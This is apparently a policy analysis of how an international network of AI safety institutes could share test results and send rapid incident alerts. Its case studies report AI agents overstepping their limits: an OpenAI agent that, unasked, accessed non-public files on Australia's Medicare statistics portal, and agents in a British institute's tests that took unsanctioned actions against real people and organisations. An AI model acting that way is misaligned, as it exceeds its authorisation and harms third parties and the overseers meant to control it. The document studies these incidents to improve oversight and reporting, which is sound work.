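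For AI institutes, it can also be unclear who the originator is. A British result may depend on a developer's unreleased model, so both the institute and the developer may have to consent. Or the British institute may find a simpler version of a jailbreak that came from the American institute. The British institute could reasonably claim the new version as its own, and the American institute could reply that it would not exist without the original. Members should settle this in advance, perhaps by requiring both institutes to consent for the first month.

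The Egmont Group's *Principles for Information Exchange Between Financial Intelligence Units* (2025) contain several ways to reduce the delay. A unit that requests information names the authorities it wants to share the answer with. It may assume consent to share with them unless the supplier explicitly refuses, and the supplier must explain a refusal. Urgent requests must include prior consent for passing the information on. The group also encourages units to send at least an interim reply within 30 business days.

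Assumed consent would suit the Network well. Kenya's institute could ask Britain's for a result and say that it wanted to share the result with the Kenyan central bank. If Britain's institute replied without objecting, Kenya's could go ahead. The target of 30 working days would be too slow, because that is six weeks and the leading AI model typically changes after about seven.

Originator control also makes accountability harder. If a British parliamentary committee asks why the institute warned ministers about a model, and the evidence came from Washington, the institute may need Washington's permission to answer fully. A standing exception would help by letting committees with the right security clearance see such material in private.

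### Why developers may share less

Adan and colleagues expected companies to be less willing to make voluntary testing agreements if they knew the results would be shared with other institutes. Sharing a document more widely makes a leak more likely. If each institute that holds it has an independent 2% chance of leaking it in a given year, the chance of a leak that year is about 4% with two institutes and about 18% with ten. Thurnherr adds that an institute without legal powers may not notice what it is missing, because it cannot ask a developer for information it does not know exists.

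The American institute's agreements show how widely one government can already share results internally. The institute reached agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI in August 2024 and later renegotiated them to fit the Trump administration's priorities, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft and xAI*. It added agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026.

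NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* gives some terms of the institute's agreements with developers. The institute can test models before and after release, and developers often provide versions with reduced safeguards or none. Evaluators from across the US government may take part, and the agreements support testing in classified settings. By May the institute had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of models still unreleased. NIST mentions no foreign partner. If a result becomes classified, the American institute will need its government's clearance to send it to Singapore or Nairobi, even if the developer doesn't object.

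Companies give the British institute access voluntarily, and that access depends more on circumstances. The institute tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before release but, at about the same time, did not get to test Anthropic's Mythos 5.1. ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* notes that this was the first time Anthropic had left the institute out of its pre-release testing. Later in September, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) reported that the institute might lose access to both companies' new models. The US government changed its position the following month.

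There is little evidence so far that wider circulation puts developers off sharing models with institutes. The British institute published its test results on the first Mythos model within six days of Anthropic's announcement, according to *How the EU and UK Can Learn From Anthropic's Mythos* (Farrell, 2026). Anthropic still gave it the next version, Mythos 5. The institute then published a post about what it called "unsanctioned agent behaviour" with Mythos 5, and did not get Mythos 5.1. The American government's instructions to developers are a better explanation for that than the post.

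A developer may also reasonably worry more about results that institutes circulate in confidence than about results they publish. It often has a chance to comment before publication, but it cannot see what ten institutes tell each other.

The simplest remedy is to name the recipients in the access agreement. A developer could agree, for instance, that all ten institutes get a two-page summary on the day of release, that three named institutes get the full report, and that nobody gets the prompts. The institute would not have to ask again for each document, and the developer would know in advance who would read what. Some developers would refuse, but members would find that out before testing began.

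### The European Commission as member and regulator

Developers may be especially wary of results reaching the EU's AI Office, because it is a regulator as well as a member of the Network. It helps enforce the EU's AI Act, which lets the Commission fine developers of general-purpose models up to 3% of their worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

Developers' behaviour this year only modestly supports this worry. By April, Britain had tested Mythos, while the Commission would not say whether the AI Office had access, according to The Decoder's *Claude Mythos is a wake-up call for Europe's AI safety apparatus*. The AI Office was then in regular contact with Anthropic under the EU's Code of Practice. In September the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, began testing Mythos 5. Business Standard's *Anthropic gives EU access to Mythos months after model's release* (2026) describes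 months of negotiation over the type and scope of access, and says American limits on foreign users made the talks harder.

Anthropic may have preferred ENISA because it does not enforce the AI Act against developers. But ENISA is also a cybersecurity agency, which makes it the natural recipient of a model that finds security flaws. Raconteur's *Anthropic denies EU access to Mythos, so OpenAi rides to the rescue* reports that OpenAI offered the EU access to GPT-5.5 in May, so the EU's role as a regulator did not deter every developer.

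Article 78 of the AI Act requires the Commission to protect trade secrets and other confidential business information, and to request only the data it strictly needs. The Commission may exchange confidential information with "regulatory authorities" outside the EU if they have agreed to keep it confidential. Most of the Network's institutes are not regulators, so it is unclear whether this provision would cover them. The AI Office may therefore find it easier to receive confidential information from its partners than to send it to them.

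Article 78 sets less clear limits on how the AI Office may use information it receives. If the British institute told the Office in confidence that a model helps users make a toxin, nothing in the article would clearly prevent the Commission from opening an investigation as a result. The developer would probably guess the source and might refuse to give the institute its next model.

The Network could exclude the AI Office from sensitive material, but it would then lose skilled evaluators and leave most EU countries without a channel. The AI Office could instead keep such material within its safety unit, away from colleagues who prepare enforcement cases. This would reassure developers only if they believed that the two groups did not discuss the material informally.

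Limiting how the recipient may use the information looks better. The Egmont Group has a similar mixture of members, because some financial intelligence units belong to the police or the courts and others are purely administrative. Under its principles, a unit should not refuse a request merely because the requesting unit has a different status. The receiving unit may use the information only for the agreed purpose and needs permission for any other use, such as a prosecution. The AI Office could likewise promise to use a partner's finding only to decide what to examine, and to gather its own evidence before acting against a developer.

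This promise would need an exception for serious danger. A regulator that knows about an immediate threat to life cannot wait for permission, and most members would not want it to. It could instead agree to tell the supplier before it acts.

Farrell wants Europe to combine Britain's quick, expert testing with the EU's power to enforce rules. The fastest way would be for the British institute to send its findings to the EU's AI Office, but developers have the most reason to resist that. If the AI Office builds up its own testing and uses its legal powers to demand information, it will depend less on what Britain can share.

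### Admitting and suspending members

Before a financial intelligence unit joins the Egmont Group, the group checks that it meets FATF's definition, is fully operational, and is willing and legally able to exchange information with all its counterparts. The unit must also be free to decide what to share and with whom. The latest charter sets out 18 requirements for this independence and gives existing members until November 2028 to meet the revised rules.

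Many AI institutes are part of ministries and take instructions from them, so the Network cannot require independence without losing members it needs. It could still ask each institute to name a contact, store documents securely and explain which domestic laws, such as freedom of information laws, might force it to disclose a partner's secrets.

The Egmont Group can suspend or expel a member that breaks the rules. In an urgent case, the chair can cut off a member's access to the secure system if there is solid evidence that the member threatens the group's security. The chair must first consult the group's committee and then ask the heads of all the member units to confirm the decision. The heads decide by consensus, but the chair may rule that the group has dealt with an objection, so a single member cannot block a decision indefinitely.

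The group has used these powers against quite different members. It suspended the Vatican's unit in November 2019 over the security of its communications and reinstated it two months later, after the unit improved its controls. Colombia's unit lost access to the system after an unauthorised disclosure of another member's information, according to AMLP Forum's *Egmont Group issues statement on FIU Colombia*. Houlihan reports in *Egmont FIUs finally suspend Russia's puppet agency Rosfin from group* that the group suspended Russia's unit for as long as necessary to protect the group's interests.

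Suspension works because a financial intelligence unit loses a great deal when it can no longer reach 181 others. The AI Network's channel would offer its members less at first, especially those that supply the most information. Being cut off would affect Kenya, but it might barely affect the United States, which hosts most of the leading developers. If the United States were suspended, the other members would lose more than it would.

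The Egmont Group has warned that when a financial intelligence unit misuses its powers, it damages its role as a link between the private sector and law enforcement. Banks still have to report suspicious transactions to that unit by law, even if they have lost confidence in it. Most AI developers, however, can stop cooperating, so an AI network would have to react to a leak faster than the Egmont Group does. Its coordinator could cut off the institute responsible on the same day, tell the developer what had leaked, and give the other members 30 days to decide whether to restore access.

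## Warning other members about an incident

An *alert* is a message that a member sends, without waiting for a request, to ask others to check or stop something immediately. For example, if an AI agent has broken into one government's computers, other governments may want to check their own the same day. The sender therefore has to act before knowing all the facts. In routine exchange, such as a report on a finished test, accuracy matters more and a week's delay does little damage. A public incident database is for people who study past cases, and an entry may be just as useful to them a year later.

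A company or network whose only way to warn people is to publish will tend to warn them late. On 16 September 2026, OpenAI published a framework for reporting cases in which its models had acted against its intentions, along with six reports. Tom's Hardware's *Australian PM says OpenAI took 84 days to email agency* notes that the post did not appear to mention a breach of an Australian government website that the company had known about since August. Under the framework, cases that affect a third party go on a "Slow Track". Delaying publication can be sensible, because a public notice may reveal an unfixed weakness, but the people affected need to know much sooner.

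The Network does not seem to have published a procedure for alerts, although the signatories of the Paris Declaration have agreed to work on rapid alerts.

### What members have to settle in advance

Members should agree on the rules for alerts before an emergency. The table lists six questions they have to settle, each with an answer that might suit a network of ten institutes.

| Question | A possible rule |
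|---|---|
| What counts as an incident? | An AI system acts without authorisation against real people, organisations or computers, or helps someone do serious harm, and other countries could be affected |
| Who must report it? | Whichever institute learns of it first, even if its own test caused it |
| To whom? | A duty officer at every institute, with a deputy |
| Within what time? | A short notice within 24 hours of a credible sign, and a fuller one within three days |
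| Who may pass it on? | Every institute, to its national cybersecurity agency and to organisations at risk |
| Who may act? | Each government, under its own laws |

The time limit for warning other members should start at the first credible sign of an incident rather than when it is proven, because an investigation can always take another week. Some alerts will therefore be false. If an institute received 50 false alerts a year and spent two hours checking each, the checks would take 100 hours, or about two and a half weeks of one person's time. A large institute has enough staff for that, but people who receive many false alarms start to ignore them. A label such as "unconfirmed" would help, as would a short message withdrawing a mistaken alert.

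Letting every institute pass on an alert without the originator's permission is an exception to originator control, but the exception can be narrow. An institute could tell a hospital to check a particular system without revealing which partner sent the warning or how the AI system got in.

Some members may not see a warning when it is sent. If nine duty officers each have a 90% chance of answering, independently of one another, the chance that all nine answer is only about 39%. If each also has an equally reliable and independent deputy, the chance that someone answers for every member rises to about 91%. Someone therefore has to keep a list of who has replied and call the rest.

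### The Medicare breach

In June 2026, OpenAI gave an internal AI agent a task that involved researching medical spending. Without being asked, the agent accessed non-public files on a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had seen patient records. Richard Marles, Australia's deputy prime minister, called the information "not particularly sensitive", according to KBIA's *OpenAI's breach of Australian health department website prompts rebuke* (2026).

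The breach is a good test case for alert systems because the government later tabled almost 100 pages of emails and text messages in parliament. Most of the dates below come from the timeline in Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026).

| Date in Australia | Event | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent reaches the files | 0 |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team records the incident | 54 |
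| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal | 83 |
| 11 September | The agency's staff notice the email | 84 |
| 15 September | The agency confirms the weakness and tells the Australian Cyber Security Centre | 88 |
| 19 September | The prime minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute learn of the breach | 92 |
| 24 September | The prime minister makes it public | 97 |

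It was still 18 June in the United States when the breach happened, so many reports count 84 days between the breach and the email. KBIA gives the date as 18 July, probably by mistake.

Australia's institute learned of the breach after 92 days. No institute knew about it for the first 54 days, so a network could not have warned anyone during that time. OpenAI found the incident only by reviewing billions of runs, and Australia's security agencies had not noticed it. In July OpenAI had admitted that its agents had breached Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The institutes could perhaps have responded by jointly asking developers to search their old records for similar behaviour. But a search of that size takes time, so it might not have uncovered the incident much sooner.

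It took another 29 days for the Australian government to learn what OpenAI already knew. The company attributed the delay to "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*. A secretariat, whether rotating or permanent, would not have helped, and nor would a central clearing house, because neither can pass on a warning it has not received.

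OpenAI had an agreement with the American institute and had given the British one access to its models, but there is no public sign that it told either institute about the incident. If one of these arrangements had required OpenAI to report incidents within three days and had let the institute warn the country affected, Australia could have heard by about 16 August, 25 days before the email arrived.

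A network could have shortened the last nine days. OpenAI emailed an inbox that Services Australia keeps for tip-offs from the public. Staff saw the email almost 36 hours later, and a weekend then passed before they began checking the claim. Tom's Hardware reports that Katy Gallagher, the responsible minister, said staff looked at the inbox once a day and that it attracted hoaxes.

The email reached Canberra at 2.42 a.m., when it was 5.42 p.m. in London. If the Network's coordinator had published an emergency number for developers, OpenAI could have called it, and a British official could have phoned the duty officer in Australia at once. Staff at a permanent secretariat could have done the same if they had a night rota, and so could a rotating secretariat, except perhaps during a handover between hosts.

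Bilateral links would have been less reliable than a clearing house. The British and Australian institutes had signed an agreement by late May to share expertise and "identify risks early", according to ITPro's *UK and Australia agree to work more closely on AI security*. This agreement could have helped only if OpenAI had thought to tell the British. If the clearing house accepted messages from developers, a single message would have reached all ten institutes.

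A working group could have written a standard form before the incident. OpenAI's email described a "security vulnerability", a phrase that many routine tip-offs also contain. A box on the form marked "an AI agent did this without instructions" might have got the message to a senior official the same day.

Even a perfect network would have saved only nine of the 92 days. It could also have warned the other nine members on 19 September, five days before the news became public, and they could then have asked OpenAI whether its agents had entered their systems too. The first message would have contained little detail, because the Australian government was not confident that it knew what the agent had done until OpenAI briefed officials on 22 September.

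Governments may also have political reasons to wait. Information Age reports that Australian officials worried that OpenAI might announce the breach before the government was ready. Telling nine other governments would have made an early leak more likely. A fixed deadline for alerts takes the decision about when to tell other members away from the people preparing a press conference.

The published accounts of the breach do not mention the Network, although Australia's institute may have warned its partners privately. The institute later helped with the government's review. The *Terms of Reference* from the prime minister's department (PM&C) states that the review would also inform Australia's work on a global approach to common standards for reporting safety incidents. The Network would be an obvious place to agree on them.

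### When the incident starts inside an institute

On 28 July 2026, the British institute discovered that AI agents it was testing had acted against real people and organisations. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, staff stopped the tests within about an hour. They later found unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs, most of them by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and the rest by an OpenAI model. The institute found no evidence that these actions caused real-world harm. Before publishing its account in August, it told GitHub, the software-sharing platform the agents had used, and contacted other affected parties.

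The behaviour had begun on 25 July, so the institute noticed it within about three days. A fast network would have been much more useful here than in the Medicare case, because the institute could have told the others that early.

The other institutes also had good reason to want the news early. AISI had given the agents internet access and switched off some of the developers' safeguards. It notes that such choices had been common in evaluations of advanced models, so another institute could have been running a similar test that week. AISI could have sent partners a two-line message asking them to pause any such tests of these models until more was known. The message would have contained no company secrets and nothing that could help an attacker, and an institute could have acted on it that afternoon. Any institute that relied on the public account had to wait at least four days.

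AISI's post does not mention the Network, so it is unclear whether the institute contacted its partners. The British government describes the Network mainly as a place for sharing best practice. *UK and Australia pact on fast moving AI security risks*, a press release from the technology ministry (DSIT), credits the Network and bilateral partnerships with developing the practices that AISI shares with research bodies abroad.

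The case also exposes a weakness in the coordinator role. If alerts go through the coordinator and the incident is the coordinator's own, the same few people have to investigate it, talk to the companies and warn everyone else, and they may be embarrassed. AISI published its mistakes, admitting that it did not reconsider the risks of internet access quickly enough as models improved and that its monitoring was not built to watch the tests as they ran. Another institute might be slower to do so. Members therefore also need each other's direct numbers for alerts, and a second institute should keep the list of replies when the coordinator is involved.

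An outside review helps with accountability, and AISI plans to work with METR on one. Including someone from another institute would give members an independent account of the incident, and that person could share the lessons with their own institute.

Developers may object to an alert about their models, particularly when an institute tested a version that the public cannot use. Access agreements should therefore let institutes share, without further permission, whatever information partners need to protect themselves. The institute could send the developer a copy of the alert at the same time.

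A direct message from a colleague is also easier to trust than a news story. Out-Law, a legal news service, reports that some commentators wondered whether the incidents were a stunt to show off the developers' new tools.

### Three older warning systems

The Soviet Union did not announce the Chernobyl accident of April 1986 for nearly three days, after a Swedish power station had detected the fallout. Five months later, governments adopted the Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident. The International Health Regulations, which nearly every country has joined, require governments to warn the World Health Organization (WHO) about dangerous outbreaks. The Forum of Incident Response and Security Teams (FIRST) connects more than 700 computer emergency teams in governments, companies and universities, without a treaty.

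| | Nuclear convention | Health regulations | FIRST |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | A radioactive release that may cross a border and threaten safety in another state | A listed disease, or an event that meets two of four criteria | The team's own judgement |
| Deadline | "Forthwith", with no number of hours | 24 hours after assessing the event | None |
| Contact point | A national contact and the International Atomic Energy Agency, available at all times | A national focal point, available at all times | Each team's own contact |
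| Compliance | No state accepted responsibility for a release detected across Europe in 2017 | In January 2020, China took about two days to answer a request due within one | No duty to report, so nothing to comply with |

Under the health regulations, officials judge an event by four criteria: whether it is serious, is unusual, might spread abroad, and might lead to restrictions on travel or trade. They can do this quickly with incomplete information. Criteria for AI incidents could be whether the system acted without authorisation, whether it affected somebody outside the test, whether other countries use the same model, and whether the behaviour is continuing. Meeting two of them would trigger an alert. The Medicare breach would have met the first two of these on the day OpenAI understood what had happened.

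The 24 hours allowed by the health regulations begin only once a government has assessed the event. Under a rule like that, OpenAI could have spent most of a month validating the facts and still met the deadline. The regulations limit such delays by expecting governments to assess urgent reports within 48 hours. The Network would need a similar limit on assessment time.

The WHO can follow up reports from other sources and ask the affected country's government to confirm them, even if the country has not reported anything itself. In the Chinese case, its staff found a public notice from Wuhan's health authority on 31 December 2019 and asked the government about it the next day. The Network's coordinator could likewise ask a member about a press report and expect an answer within a day.

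Nuclear accidents are easier to detect from abroad than most AI incidents. Monitoring stations detected a radioactive release in 2017, and researchers later traced it to the southern Urals, although Russia denied responsibility. If an AI agent covertly reads files in Canberra, no instrument in Stockholm will detect it. Silence from an AI developer is therefore weaker evidence that nothing has happened than silence from a nuclear operator.

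Neither treaty fines a state that fails to report. People know about failures to report mainly because someone else detected the event, so nobody can say how often states comply.

FIRST relies on trust between teams. Existing members sponsor newcomers, and teams mark messages with colours that show who may see them: red for the named recipients, amber for the recipient's organisation and any of its clients who need to know, green for the wider community, and clear for everyone. The Network could mark alerts amber by default, so an institute could warn the agencies and companies at risk without first asking permission.

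AI institutes should probably use the computer emergency teams as well as copy them. The Medicare breach was partly an ordinary security problem, and the Australian Cyber Security Centre was better placed than an AI institute to fix it. The institute's job would be to work out whether the same model might do something similar in another country.

### Legal duties to report

A network can forward only what its members know, so laws that make developers report are at least as important as its own rules.

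The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the AI Office "without undue delay". The EU's voluntary Code of Practice adds deadlines for a first report, counted from when the developer learns that its model was involved. Developers have two days to report serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and fifteen for other serious harm.

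Since January 2026, California has required large developers to report critical safety incidents. They have 15 days to tell the state's Office of Emergency Services, or 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, sets a 72-hour limit.

These laws probably would not have clearly covered the Medicare breach. California's definition focuses on deaths, injuries, catastrophic risks and models that deceive their own developers, whereas this agent read statistics that were not very sensitive. The breach does not fit the EU's list of serious harms well either, though a lawyer might argue that it counted as a serious cybersecurity breach under the Code. If OpenAI had reported it, the report would have gone to Californian or EU authorities, and neither law requires the developer to tell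 the Australian government.

Australia currently leaves disclosure to the companies, according to Computertrends' Czech report *Austrálie zpřísňuje dohled nad umělou inteligencí po průniku agenta OpenAI*. On 10 November the government accepted all 18 recommendations of its review. CNA's *Australia tightens AI oversight rules after OpenAI agent breached government website* reports that the government will require companies to report immediately when their models go rogue. However, the review recommended only that the government "consider mandatory, time-bound AI safety reporting", as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026). The government plans to introduce the legislation next year.

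If OpenAI had been under a duty to report within three days of 12 August, Australia's institute would have learned of the breach after about 66 days instead of 92. With a good contact point as well, the delay would have been about 57 days, including 54 when OpenAI itself did not know about the breach.

An Australian parliamentary committee wants the government to place independent experts inside leading AI companies to report safety findings and incidents, according to Xinhua's *Australian inquiry calls for independent safety checks of AI companies* (2026). This is the proposal most likely to shorten those 54 days. Experts with access to the records might have found the breach sooner, although a few people cannot read billions of runs. They could more realistically check whether the company was searching for such behaviour at all.

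The threat of punishment can discourage prompt reporting. The Australian review also suggests exploring a criminal offence for companies that fail to take reasonable steps to prevent harm by their models. A company's lawyers might respond by asking staff to write down less and investigate for longer before reporting. The review therefore recommends exploring protections for those who disclose incidents and near misses, similar to existing limits on how the government may use what companies tell it about cyberattacks. This seems right if the protection covers only the report. A company should still be liable for the harm itself and for hiding it.

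OpenAI and Anthropic both told the Australian parliament that they would welcome a duty to report. Large companies can comply easily, and a common rule would spare them the accusation of being slower than a rival. It would be cheaper for everyone if the ten members agreed on one form, which a developer could fill in once and send to every country affected.

### The channel between Washington and Beijing

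The United States and China agreed on a channel in September 2026, but it is still unclear which incidents it will cover, who will answer and how quickly. A channel also works only if both sides use it. After the United States shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023, the Pentagon asked for a call between the two defence ministers, and Beijing declined.

The American institute is the only member of the Network whose government is on this channel. If China warned Washington that an AI agent was attacking banks in several countries, including Singapore, then Singapore would need to know at once. Washington could pass on the warning only if its understanding with Beijing allowed that. The other nine members should ask for this permission now, at least for a short message that names the systems at risk and leaves out the source.

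A warning may also need to go the other way. If the Korean institute found that a Chinese model was acting against companies in Seoul, sending the warning through Washington would be slow and might make Beijing suspicious. Korea has a more direct route, because the national computer emergency teams of China, Japan and Korea have cooperated under an agreement since 2011. To use it, the Korean institute would need contact details for Korea's team.
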